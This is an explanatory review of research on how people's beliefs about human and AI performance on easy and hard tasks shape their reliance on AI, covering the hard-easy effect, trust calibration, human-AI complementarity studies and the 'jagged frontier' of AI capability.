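# How beliefs about human performance on easy and hard tasks shape reliance on AI

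## The comparison behind a decision to rely on AI

People rely on AI when they let a system carry out a task, or let its advice settle a judgement they would otherwise make themselves. Students do this with homework questions, radiologists with scans, and drivers on motorways. Engineers and psychologists studied the same behaviour in pilots and plant operators long before chatbots existed. They found that some operators left a machine in charge while it went wrong, and others switched off a machine that would have helped them.

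A person deciding whether to rely on an AI compares how well it will probably do with how well a human would do. That human may be the person deciding, a particular colleague or people in general. Much of the research examines whether users overestimate or underestimate the AI, but they can also misjudge the human. Someone who wrongly thinks that most people can answer a quiz question may turn down an AI even when they judge its abilities quite accurately. The evidence on whether such mistakes actually affect reliance in this way comes from quizzes, school mathematics, forecasts, lie detection, driving, medicine and everyday work.

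### The rule and an example

Suppose a task either succeeds or fails, and the AI and the human would need the same time, money and effort. Let A be the AI's chance of success and H that of the human comparator, whichever person the AI would replace. Handing the task to the AI is then the better choice exactly when A > H. But people can't see A or H directly, so they hand the task over when they believe A is greater than H.

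A task's human difficulty is the share of people who get it wrong, and its AI difficulty is the failure rate of a given AI system. A task that is harder for people isn't necessarily harder for AI. AI systems succeed at some tasks that most people find hard and fail at some that most people find easy, a pattern researchers call jagged capability.

Suppose 90% of people answer an easy quiz question correctly, and the AI is right 80% of the time. On a hard question, 30% of people are right and the AI is right 60% of the time. Someone who knows all four figures would give the easy question to a person and the hard one to the AI, and could expect 75% correct on average. Using people for both would average 60%, and using the AI for both would average 70%.

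Now let one belief go wrong at a time, while the other stays accurate.

| Error | Easy question (people 90%, AI 80%) | Hard question (people 30%, AI 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI overrated | Wrong choice if the AI seems better than 90% | Choice stays right |
| AI underrated | Choice stays right | Wrong choice if the AI seems worse than 30% |
| People overrated | Choice stays right | Wrong choice if people seem better than 60% |
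| People underrated | Wrong choice if people seem worse than 80% | Choice stays right |

In half of the cells, an error of any size is harmless. In the other half, an error matters only if it is large enough to reverse the comparison. A person who believes that 55% of people can answer the hard question is off by 25 points but still chooses correctly, whereas a person who believes that 75% can answer the easy question is off by only 15 points but wrongly relies on the AI. A wrong choice reduces the chance of a correct answer by the true gap between A and H, which is 10 points on the easy question and 30 on the hard one, so the choices that are easiest to reverse also lose the least accuracy.

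Errors can also cancel. If someone overrates both people and the AI by 25 points on the hard question, they still compare the two correctly. This matters because people who judge an AI by human standards may well overrate both or underrate both.

Psychologists have observed that people tend to overestimate performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, which is called the hard-easy effect. If people also have accurate beliefs about the AI, this tendency predicts that they will rely on it too much for easy tasks and too little for hard ones. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites experiments in which workers relied more on AI advice as tasks got harder. These results are consistent with the prediction, because a perfectly informed person in the example also relies more on AI for hard tasks, and the prediction is that reliance rises too little.

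Equal costs are a convenient fiction, and Huang and colleagues show what happens without them. In their model a worker gains a benefit from success, suffers a loss from failure, and pays a cost for doing the task. If nobody checks the AI's output, handing over pays when

(benefit + loss) × (A − H) + (human's cost − AI's cost) > 0.

In one of their illustrations, the benefit is 8, the loss is 6, the AI's success rate is 65%, the worker's is 75%, and the AI's cost is zero. Using the weaker AI lowers the worker's expected value by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4, so the worker prefers it to working alone whenever the task takes more than 1.4 in effort. This worker holds no false belief, so anyone who attributes misplaced reliance to mistaken beliefs has to rule out the wish to save effort.

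Checking the AI's output changes the comparison again, because the worker can catch some of its failures and redo the task. With the same success rates, a worker who notices half of the AI's errors has a 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 78%, chance of success, compared with 75% when working alone. The worker's ability now affects both how well they would do without the AI and how well they can fix its mistakes.

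In this model, for any given amount of checking, the worker does best to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny change in ability can switch the best choice from one to the other. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) instead models a worker who already uses an AI and must decide how much effort to put into each project. Even modest misjudgements of the AI can then do harm. A worker who overrates it withdraws effort too fast, so that a more capable AI can lower joint performance, while one who underrates it still gains from better AI, but more slowly. The reversal condition therefore applies only to yes-or-no choices, which most experiments on the subject use.

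### Trust is not reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on autopilots, process control and similar systems, supplied much of this field's vocabulary. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Trust is the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, or find that the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Lee and See also cite work in which people rejected automated aids more often than human ones, even though their own reports suggested that they preferred the automated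 aids.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. They add two finer requirements: resolution, the degree to which trust changes as capability changes, and specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system.

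The quiz example shows why the finer requirements matter, for beliefs about people as well as about the AI. A person may know that the AI averages 70% over the two questions and that people average 60%, but be unable to tell an easy question from a hard one. That person hands both questions to the AI and scores 70%, when 75% was possible.

Calibration in this sense leaves out human performance. A driver could know exactly how often a self-driving system fails and still rely on it too much or too little because they are wrong about how often people crash. Lee and See do list the operator's self-confidence among the factors besides trust that affect behaviour. An abstract, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, cites a small body of research suggesting that when people switch the automation on and off themselves, trust and self-confidence in combination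 affect the decision, while the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task do not. This is an early form of the comparison, in which people compare the automation with themselves.

### When is reliance excessive?

Researchers commonly measure overreliance on advice in two ways, which can classify the same answer differently. The older method compares the advice with the person's final answer. A wrong final answer counts as overreliance if the AI's advice was wrong and as underreliance if the advice was right. The other method measures how the person responded to the advice, so it also requires an answer given before the person saw the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the older method, ten used the other, and two assessed whether the AI's influence had been beneficial or harmful.

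If a person answers wrongly, receives equally wrong advice and stays wrong, an outcome-based measure counts this as overreliance, although the advice may have changed nothing. A response-based measure excludes such cases and records two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched answers when they began wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. The response-based measure is more informative, but it requires people to answer before they see any advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. Outside such experiments, many people consult a chatbot before they have formed a view of their own.

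Neither method quite tests the decision rule. Someone who always follows the AI on the hard question does what the rule recommends, but will still get a wrong answer 40% of the time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have used the AI too little. But judged by the bad advice they accepted, the same people seem to have used it too much.

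Guo and colleagues' remedy is to compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the human's recommendation and the AI's, and knows how to weigh them. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which someone sides with the AI. Overreliance means siding with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and underreliance means doing so less often. They then divide the shortfall in performance into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Two people might both side with the AI in 70% of disagreements, as the ideal decision-maker would, while one picks the right 70% and the other picks at random. The second person could improve, but not by trusting the AI more or less overall. Beliefs about how people perform in general mainly affect the overall level of reliance, while picking the right cases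 requires beliefs that reflect the difficulty of each case.

All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many real decisions have no known right answer. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks an app for directions. The app correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and as a storm worsens, the hiker slips and injures their head. There is no good answer to whether the hiker was right to trust the app, because the hiker had never decided what the path was supposed to achieve. The objection matters little for a general-knowledge quiz, but more for choices about medical treatment, where patients may want several things at once.

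### Do people and AI do better together?

If people followed the rule case by case, a person with an AI should often do better than either alone, a result called complementarity or synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between averages in units of the spread of the scores. The combination did better than humans alone, with an effect of 0.64.

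The average combines two opposite results. When humans alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination outperformed both, with an effect of 0.46. When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI, with an effect of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate both patterns with two tasks from a single set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate on each task. People classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, four points below the AI alone.

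*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives conditions for a person and an AI together to beat either alone. If people keep every answer on which they and the AI agree, the combination beats the AI only if people overrule it rightly more often than wrongly. It beats the person only if people adopt the AI's answers rightly more often than wrongly. Among the bird-watchers, right overrulings exceeded wrong ones by 17 points, and right adoptions exceeded wrong ones by 9 points. Among the review readers, right adoptions exceeded wrong ones by 14 points, but wrong overrulings exceeded right ones by 4 points.

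Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the review readers overruled a more accurate AI because people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust themselves. This is a plausible hypothesis, but readers would behave in much the same way if they thought people were good at spotting fake reviews, or if they underrated the AI. The meta-analysis compares performance, so we cannot use it to tell these beliefs apart. It also covers a very mixed set of experiments, and their results vary far more than chance would produce.

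The overall shortfall persists with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, screen and code 420 papers on generative systems, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. As in the earlier work, people improved more over working alone when the AI was better than they were at the task. The paper does not break down synergy in the same way. The researchers audited only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and few experiments in the set had tested the AI alone, so the 0.35 estimate is less certain than the 0.53.

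Individual studies do find complementarity. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone. They also did better with GPT-4o than without it on questions it could not solve by itself, which is hard to explain by copying.

The poor average result may be partly due to how the experiments were designed. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Synergy was somewhat better with this feedback (0.12) than without it (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When participants received explanations from the AI but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative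 (−0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have other causes. Still, participants in most of these experiments never learned how often they or the AI were right, so they had to rely on the beliefs they brought with them.

### Three links to test

For mistaken beliefs about people to cause misplaced reliance, three things have to hold.

- People misjudge human performance, and the error changes with the difficulty of the task. A constant error would also distort choices, but it could not explain why someone relies too much on easy tasks and too little on hard ones.
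- Those beliefs enter the comparison. People could misjudge one another badly and still choose an AI by its reputation, by habit or by how much work it saves, without a thought for how a human would do.
- Changing the beliefs changes reliance. A correlation is not enough, because a confident person may differ from a hesitant one in skill, in experience with AI or in willingness to make an effort. The cleanest test tells some participants, chosen at random, how well people actually do, leaves their information about the AI and the cost of using it alone, and then records what they choose.

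A null result in that last test should be interpreted carefully, because the decision rule can also predict one. If the new information doesn't change whether participants believe people or the AI perform better, the rule predicts that their yes-or-no choices will stay the same.

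## General-knowledge tests: misjudging how well people do

Quizzes make it easy to check beliefs about human performance because each question has a known answer. Psychologists have used them for decades, mostly without AI, to ask people how well they and others did. People misjudge both, but their estimates of others are usually less accurate.

### Confidence on easy and hard questions

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, published the best-known demonstration of the hard-easy effect in 1977. Participants read a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. They picked one and gave the probability that they were right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Someone is well calibrated if four in five of the answers they give with 80% confidence are correct.

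Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, summarise 16 of these experiments and parts of experiments. The share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People therefore overrated themselves by at least 22 points on the hardest set and underrated themselves by at least 6 points on the easiest. Average confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, so people could tell that some tests were harder than others, but they didn't adjust their confidence enough.

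On some very hard tasks, participants' confident answers were no more accurate than their hesitant ones. They judged whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a picture (53% right), or whether a share price would be higher in three weeks (47% right). A little knowledge helped people who classified handwriting as European or American. Those who had studied ten labelled samples got 71% of new samples right and were much better calibrated than those who had studied unlabelled samples, who got 51% right.

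The effect comes from the difficulty of the questions, not from some people being boastful. When the researchers divided 50 psychology graduate students by how much they knew, the least knowledgeable got 85% of the easy questions right and gave an average confidence of 82%. The most knowledgeable got 69% of the hard questions right and gave an average confidence of 71%. So the weaker students were slightly underconfident on easy questions, and the stronger ones were slightly overconfident on hard questions. Expertise made no difference when the questions were equally hard. The graduate students were as well calibrated on psychology as on general knowledge when they got 76% right on both.

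### Comparisons with other people

These experiments measured confidence in one's own answers. In 1999 the psychologist Justin Kruger asked students to rank themselves against their classmates on four easy and four difficult skills, using a percentile from 0 to 100. If everyone in a group ranks themselves correctly, the average is 50. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman report Kruger's figures in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (2022). For the easy skills, the average was 59 for using a computer mouse, 62 for saving money, 64 for cycling and 65 for driving. For the difficult skills, it was 28 for chess, 26 for juggling, 25 for programming and 46 for telling jokes. Telling jokes was the least difficult of the four, and its average was too close to 50 to count as a difference.

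Overplacement means ranking oneself too high, and underplacement means ranking oneself too low. Chess and cycling differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Korbmacher and colleagues repeated the study with 756 American online workers and gave some of them easier or harder versions of the same skills. For example, some people rated their ability to save 3% of their income and others their ability to save 20%, while some rated their ability to juggle two balls and others four. The easy versions produced overplacement and the hard ones underplacement, which is good evidence that difficulty itself affects how people rank themselves.

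Kruger attributed this to egocentrism. People start from their own ability, which is high for cycling and low for juggling, and forget that everyone else finds cycling easy and juggling hard too. Students' ratings of their own ability strongly predicted the percentiles they gave themselves, while their ratings of their classmates' ability hardly did. For juggling, the standardised weights were 0.89 for their own ability and −0.16 for their classmates'.

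Moore and Small (2007), in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, object that this pattern would appear even if nobody made any mistake. If every student in a class knows their own height and the class average, and says whether they are taller or shorter than average, then their own height explains all the differences between their answers. The average explains none, because everybody gives the same figure for it. Egocentrism also doesn't explain why people's separate judgements of themselves and of others are wrong, because it describes only how people combine the two.

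### Eighteen quizzes

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, measured both judgements on the same quizzes. They recruited 82 people, mostly in their twenties, at Carnegie Mellon University. Each took 18 ten-question quizzes on science, films, history, sport, geography and music, with one easy, one medium and one hard quiz in every block of three. Before each quiz, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant by giving a probability for every score from 0 to 10. They estimated both scores again after taking the quiz, and the other person's once more after marking their own answers. They earned up to $25 for ranking well and up to $2 for each accurate set of probabilities, which gave them reasons to try hard and report what they believed.

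On the easy quizzes, people scored an average of 8.86 out of 10 but estimated just after finishing that they had scored 8.64. On the hard quizzes, they averaged 0.71 but estimated 1.50. This is the hard-easy effect again, but in people's estimates of their total scores instead of their judgments about single answers.

People made the opposite error when they compared themselves with someone else. On the easy quizzes, they underrated their own scores but placed themselves 0.48 points too high relative to the other person. On the hard quizzes, they overrated their own scores but placed themselves 1.36 points too low. Moore and Healy subtracted any real difference between the two scores to get these figures. On the medium quizzes, both kinds of error were close to zero.

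The two results can both be true only if participants misjudged the other person's score even more than their own. If the other people did as well on average as the participants, the figures imply that participants expected the other person to score about 8.2 on an easy quiz, which is 0.7 too low, and about 2.9 on a hard one, which is 2.2 too high. Individual guesses varied a lot around these averages.

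### Why both estimates shrink towards the middle

Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know little about their own performance and less about anyone else's, so they fall back on what they expected beforehand.

Before a quiz, a player expects some average score, m. The player's actual score is the average score on that quiz, which depends on how easy it is, plus the player's own skill or luck. After the quiz, the player has a gut feeling about their score, y, which is right on average but noisy. A gut feeling of 9 when the player expected 5 could mean that the score is 9, or that the player got some trick questions wrong without noticing. A sensible player therefore settles on an estimate between 5 and 9.

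The player must then guess somebody else's score. A high score may mean that the quiz was easy and others did well too, or that this player was unusually good or lucky. Since the player can't tell which, their estimate for the other person moves less far from 5.

Three variances determine how far each estimate moves: how much the player expects quizzes to differ in difficulty (vS), how much people differ on the same quiz (vL), and how noisy the gut feeling is (vE). From the model's assumptions,

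own score = m + (y − m) × (vS + vL) / (vS + vL + vE)

other's score = m + (y − m) × vS / (vS + vL + vE).

(The paper prints a different weight for a player's own score, but it belongs to the average score. It would leave players doubting their score even when they knew it exactly.)

If m is 5 and the variances are 6, 3 and 1, the player's estimate of their own score moves nine tenths of the way from 5 to the gut feeling, and their estimate of the other person's score moves six tenths of the way. On an easy quiz where everybody scores 9 and the gut feeling is accurate, the player estimates 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6 for themselves and 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.4 for the other person. On a hard quiz where everybody scores 1, the estimates are 1.4 and 2.6.

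| Quiz | True average | Belief about own score | Belief about another's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, easy | 9 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Worked example, hard | 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Experiment, easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | about 8.2 |
| Experiment, hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | about 2.9 |

The errors in the example go in the same directions as the real ones, but they are equally large on easy and hard quizzes, while the real errors were much larger on hard quizzes. Moore and Healy suggest that people know whether they have answered an easy question correctly, such as what the capital of the United States is, but are much less sure about the best-selling album of all time and whether anyone else would know it.

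This explanation can work even if people are imperfect statisticians, as long as their estimates end up between their expectations and the evidence, and they revise their estimates more for themselves than for others. Participants met both conditions. After the quiz, they changed their own expected score by 3.4 points on average and the other person's by 2.6. Their earlier expectations also had more than three times as much weight in their estimates of the other person as in their estimates of themselves.

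If this is right, practice alone shouldn't help much, because people can learn little from one quiz about how hard the next will be. Participants saw their own score and the other person's after every round, but their errors did not steadily decline over 18 rounds. Information about the current quiz, however, can change these errors. In one of Moore and Small's experiments, telling people more about their own performance increased both overplacement and underplacement, while telling them more about other people's performance reduced both.

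The model explains only beliefs that people form after attempting a task, but people often decide whether to use an AI before they attempt it. Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, asked 410 people in Paris and Montreal to estimate their chances of success before and during an anagram game. The game had three levels, and after each one players could stop or risk some of their winnings on a harder one. Players were underconfident about the easy first level and overconfident about the later ones. After the first level, 357 players could keep €10 or go on, receiving €14 if they passed the second level and €4 if they failed. Ignoring the chance of a bigger prize at the third level, going on was financially worthwhile only for players with at least a 60% chance of passing. About 275 went on, and 85 of them passed.

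Lévy-Garboua and colleagues attribute this to doubt. A player who expects to succeed but isn't sure imagines reasons they might fail and gives them some weight. A player who expects to fail does the same with reasons they might succeed. This also pulls confidence towards the middle, even if the player has no experience of the task.

### How much of the effect is statistics?

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that most of the original hard-easy effect comes from how researchers measured it. They don't dispute the raw numbers, but argue that the same numbers would turn up even if people had no tendency to misjudge hard or easy questions.

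One problem is that the confidence scale runs only from 50% to 100%. Someone who gets every question right can err only by reporting too little confidence on average, and someone who gets half right can err only by reporting too much. Careless reporting will therefore look like underconfidence on easy tests and overconfidence on hard ones.

Another is that accuracy enters the calculation twice, as the measure of difficulty and as part of overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy. Suppose four groups all have a true accuracy of 75% and report 75% confidence. By luck, two score 80% and two score 70%. The lucky groups look underconfident by 5 points on an "easy" test, and the unlucky ones look overconfident by 5 points on a "hard" test, although all four were perfectly calibrated. Regression to the mean adds to this, because when confidence and accuracy are imperfectly related, the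 cases with the lowest accuracy tend to have less extreme confidence.

The choice of questions also matters, because quiz writers like surprising facts. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* notes that many people confuse absinthe with amethyst, which is a precious stone. Lichtenstein and colleagues had themselves warned about "deceptive" questions, such as whether potatoes come from Ireland or Bolivia. Someone whose hunches work well in everyday life can look overconfident on a test full of such questions.

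To test this last point, Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results from questions that researchers had picked with 35 from questions drawn at random from a natural category, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% in both groups. Accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence fell from 9 points to 1.

Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin had already objected in 1992 that overconfidence disappears on random questions because they are easier, as the hard-easy effect predicts. They had also found overconfidence on randomly drawn questions about American states, which people answered correctly between 49% and 68% of the time. Juslin and colleagues replied by comparing picked and random sets that were equally hard, with 65% of answers correct in each. Overconfidence was 10 points on the picked questions and 5 on the random ones.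 Selection therefore matters even when difficulty is matched, but some overconfidence remains without it.

They then corrected 17 of their own random sets for two of the measurement problems, the ends of the scale and counting accuracy twice. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. Afterward, it fell by 2.0 points, which wasn't clearly different from zero. Juslin and colleagues urge caution about applying one correction on top of another.

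Part of this criticism doesn't apply to some of the evidence for the effect. Lichtenstein and colleagues used questions from an earlier test to make one hard test and one easy test, which they gave to new groups of 48 and 45 people. The same pattern appeared, and luck in the new groups' answers couldn't have affected which test counted as hard. Moore and Healy also fixed the difficulty of their quizzes in advance. But they chose their questions deliberately, because a random selection would have mixed easy and hard ones, and the average scores of 8.86 and 0.71 were very close to the ends of a ten-point scale.

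For someone deciding whether to use an AI, it matters which part of the objection is right. If people report their confidence carelessly but act on a more accurate private belief, their choices will be better than their answers suggest. But shrinkage towards a prior expectation is a real error in what people believe. Moore and Healy think it is a reasonable response to poor information, but it can still lead people to the wrong choice. If selection is the main cause, experiments that use tricky questions will exaggerate how badly people misjudge performance on everyday tasks.

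The objection also applies mainly to people's confidence in their own answers, which is all that Juslin and colleagues' data cover. People make larger errors when they judge how well others do, and those errors are the ones that matter when an AI would replace someone else.

### What this predicts about AI

Suppose people know exactly how accurate an AI is and choose between it and another person. The beliefs of Moore and Healy's participants show where people would choose wrongly, although the participants never faced such a choice themselves.

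On the easy quizzes, people got 89% of the questions right, but participants expected someone else to get about 82%. An AI that is right 85% of the time would look better than a person despite being worse, so the error favours overreliance. On the hard quizzes, people got 7% right, but participants expected someone else to get about 29%. An AI that is right 20% of the time would look worse than a person despite being nearly three times as accurate, so here the error favours underreliance.

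Misjudging how well people do leads to a wrong choice between a person and an AI only when the AI's accuracy falls between people's actual accuracy and what others believe it to be. That gap is about 7 percentage points on the easy quizzes and 22 on the hard ones, so mistaken beliefs about people can cause underreliance across a wider range of AI accuracies than overreliance. An AI that gets 95% right on both kinds of quiz is outside both gaps, and people who know its accuracy would correctly choose it however badly they judge each other.

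Participants misjudged their own scores in the same direction as other people's, but by less. They thought they had got 86% right on the easy quizzes and 15% on the hard ones, which was off by about 2 and 8 points respectively. On an easy quiz, someone with these beliefs would trust themselves over an AI that is right 84% of the time, and the AI over another person. On a hard quiz, they would trust another person over an AI that is right 20% of the time, and the AI over themselves. Survey respondents could therefore give opposite answers about whether an AI is "better than people", depending on whether they compare it with themselves or with others.

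The prediction can reverse when people hear how an AI compares with humans, as they often do, and not what share of questions it gets right. Suppose they learn only that it does slightly better than the average person. On easy tasks, overplacement then causes underreliance, because someone who wrongly thinks they are well above average will turn the AI down. On hard tasks, underplacement causes overreliance, because someone who wrongly thinks they are below average may accept an AI that is slightly worse than they are.

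Before they saw a quiz, participants expected a score of 5.36 out of 10 both for themselves and for the other person. Someone who has to choose at that point will misjudge scores on easy and hard quizzes by far more than someone who has just finished them, but won't misjudge other people's scores any more than their own.

This reasoning assumes that beliefs about the AI are fixed and accurate, and they may be neither. Moore and Small's account also applies when neither party is oneself. They found the same pattern when people compared two others and had more information about one of them. Someone who knows less about an AI than about people might therefore underrate the AI even more than they underrate people on easy tasks, and overrate it even more on hard ones. They would then rely on it too little on easy tasks and too much on hard ones. The direction of the error depends on what people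 believe about the AI at each level of difficulty and how well it actually performs at that level.

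## Where human difficulty and AI difficulty differ

The predictions about quizzes assumed that people know how accurate the AI is, but most users have to guess. The obvious clue is how hard the task would be for a person, though computer scientists knew long before chatbots that this can be misleading.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. A common explanation is that sight and movement evolved over millions of years, while abstract reasoning is much more recent. People notice each step of a long multiplication, but they see without noticing any effort, so they have little idea how much work seeing takes.

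### The consultants and the jagged frontier

The term "jagged technological frontier" comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues report in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026; working paper 2023). Tasks that look equally hard to a professional can lie on opposite sides of this frontier. People do better with AI than without it on tasks inside the frontier, and worse on tasks outside it.

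Each of the 758 consultants first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well.

For 385 of the consultants, the main task was developing a shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps that included brainstorming and writing a press release. Graders scored the work from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those who also had the introduction averaged 5.9. The AI users finished more of the steps and reached the last one about a quarter sooner.

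The other 373 consultants advised a company on which of its brands had the most potential to grow. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when it had all the material. About 84% of those without AI picked the right brand, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong.

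Consultants would have done better on the brand task without the AI, so they relied on it too much, but we can't determine why from this experiment. They may have overrated GPT-4. They may also have wanted to save effort, since those with AI spent 18% to 30% less time on the task. The researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the result proves that such tasks exist but not how common they are. The claim that the two tasks were equally hard rests on the researchers' judgement, because designing a shoe has no right answer and so no failure rate to calculate.

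### Do AI errors follow human difficulty?

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested the relationship much more widely. They gave 32 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, addition problems of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and everyday text editing. The models dated from 2020 to 2023 and included GPT-3, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA. They asked each question in 15 wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers.

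The researchers measured human difficulty by asking online participants how likely people were to fail various questions. They then found a feature that predicted these estimates, such as the number of letters in an anagram, and used it to score every question from 0 to 100. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50. These scores represent the failure rates people expect, which may differ from the real ones, but users have only their expectations to rely on.

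Accuracy fell as human difficulty rose for almost every model and type of task, so human difficulty was a useful guide on average. But a user who wants to know when to stop checking the AI's answers needs a level of difficulty below which it is always right, and Zhou and colleagues found almost no such level. The exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty. On other tasks, GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on medium and hard questions and still failed some easy ones. No LLaMA model got even 60% right at the easiest level.

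The oldest models often produced something that wasn't an answer at all, which warned users that the model had failed. Later models nearly always gave a plausible answer, even when it was wrong. When participants in a second study judged whether the models' answers were correct, they misjudged between 10% and 40% of them, according to the technology news site Futurism. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and many of the anagrams, which take little work to check. On the other tasks, they didn't reliably catch errors at any level of difficulty. Most participants weren't experts, and specialists might have caught more errors.

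### What reasoning models changed

Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, and warned that these might behave differently. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested such models on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. Hundreds of thousands of candidates had taken each exam, so the researchers knew how often people actually got each question wrong.

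GPT-5.1 got 9% of the questions right when it answered immediately and 93% when it reasoned first. Reasoning also weakened the link between human difficulty and the models' accuracy. The candidates' error rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy across questions without reasoning, and 18% with it. When the leading models reasoned, their error rates rose by less than 4 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the human error rate. This is partly because a model that gets nearly everything right makes few errors that could follow any pattern. In some weaker models, reasoning instead brought errors closer to the human pattern.

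Extra reasoning can turn right answers into wrong ones. Among 204 questions that fewer than 60% of candidates got wrong, one version of the Chinese model Qwen answered 11 correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. On the 23 hardest questions, reasoning raised its score from zero to six, but a Qwen model a quarter of the size solved nine. The models' average scores alone would not have been enough to predict these results.

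How closely AI difficulty follows human difficulty also depends on the task. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested sentences that lead readers to misread them at first, and found that language models and people mostly agree about which kinds are hardest. Model size made little difference to that agreement, but larger models matched people more closely on which sentences of the same kind were harder. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested computer code deliberately made hard to read. Human and AI accuracy correlated at 0.30 to 0.47 for four small reasoning models, but close to zero for models not specialised in reasoning.

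Even when human and AI difficulty are positively correlated, models can fail at tasks most people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found the words "loll" and "illicit" in word puzzles, while the models missed them 98% of the time. One likely reason is that language models process text in chunks, not letter by letter. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people had solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people had failed on all three attempts.

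People and AI can also fail for different reasons. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled studies of AI marking short exam answers and found that the AI didn't reliably do badly on the questions where human markers disagreed. Human markers disagree when an answer or the marking guide is ambiguous, while a model may fail because of a child's unusual spelling.

### Late 2026: proofs and coffee mugs

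The strongest models now contribute to research on famous problems in mathematics. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a program that checks proofs. They also describe simple questions that leading models still get wrong. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

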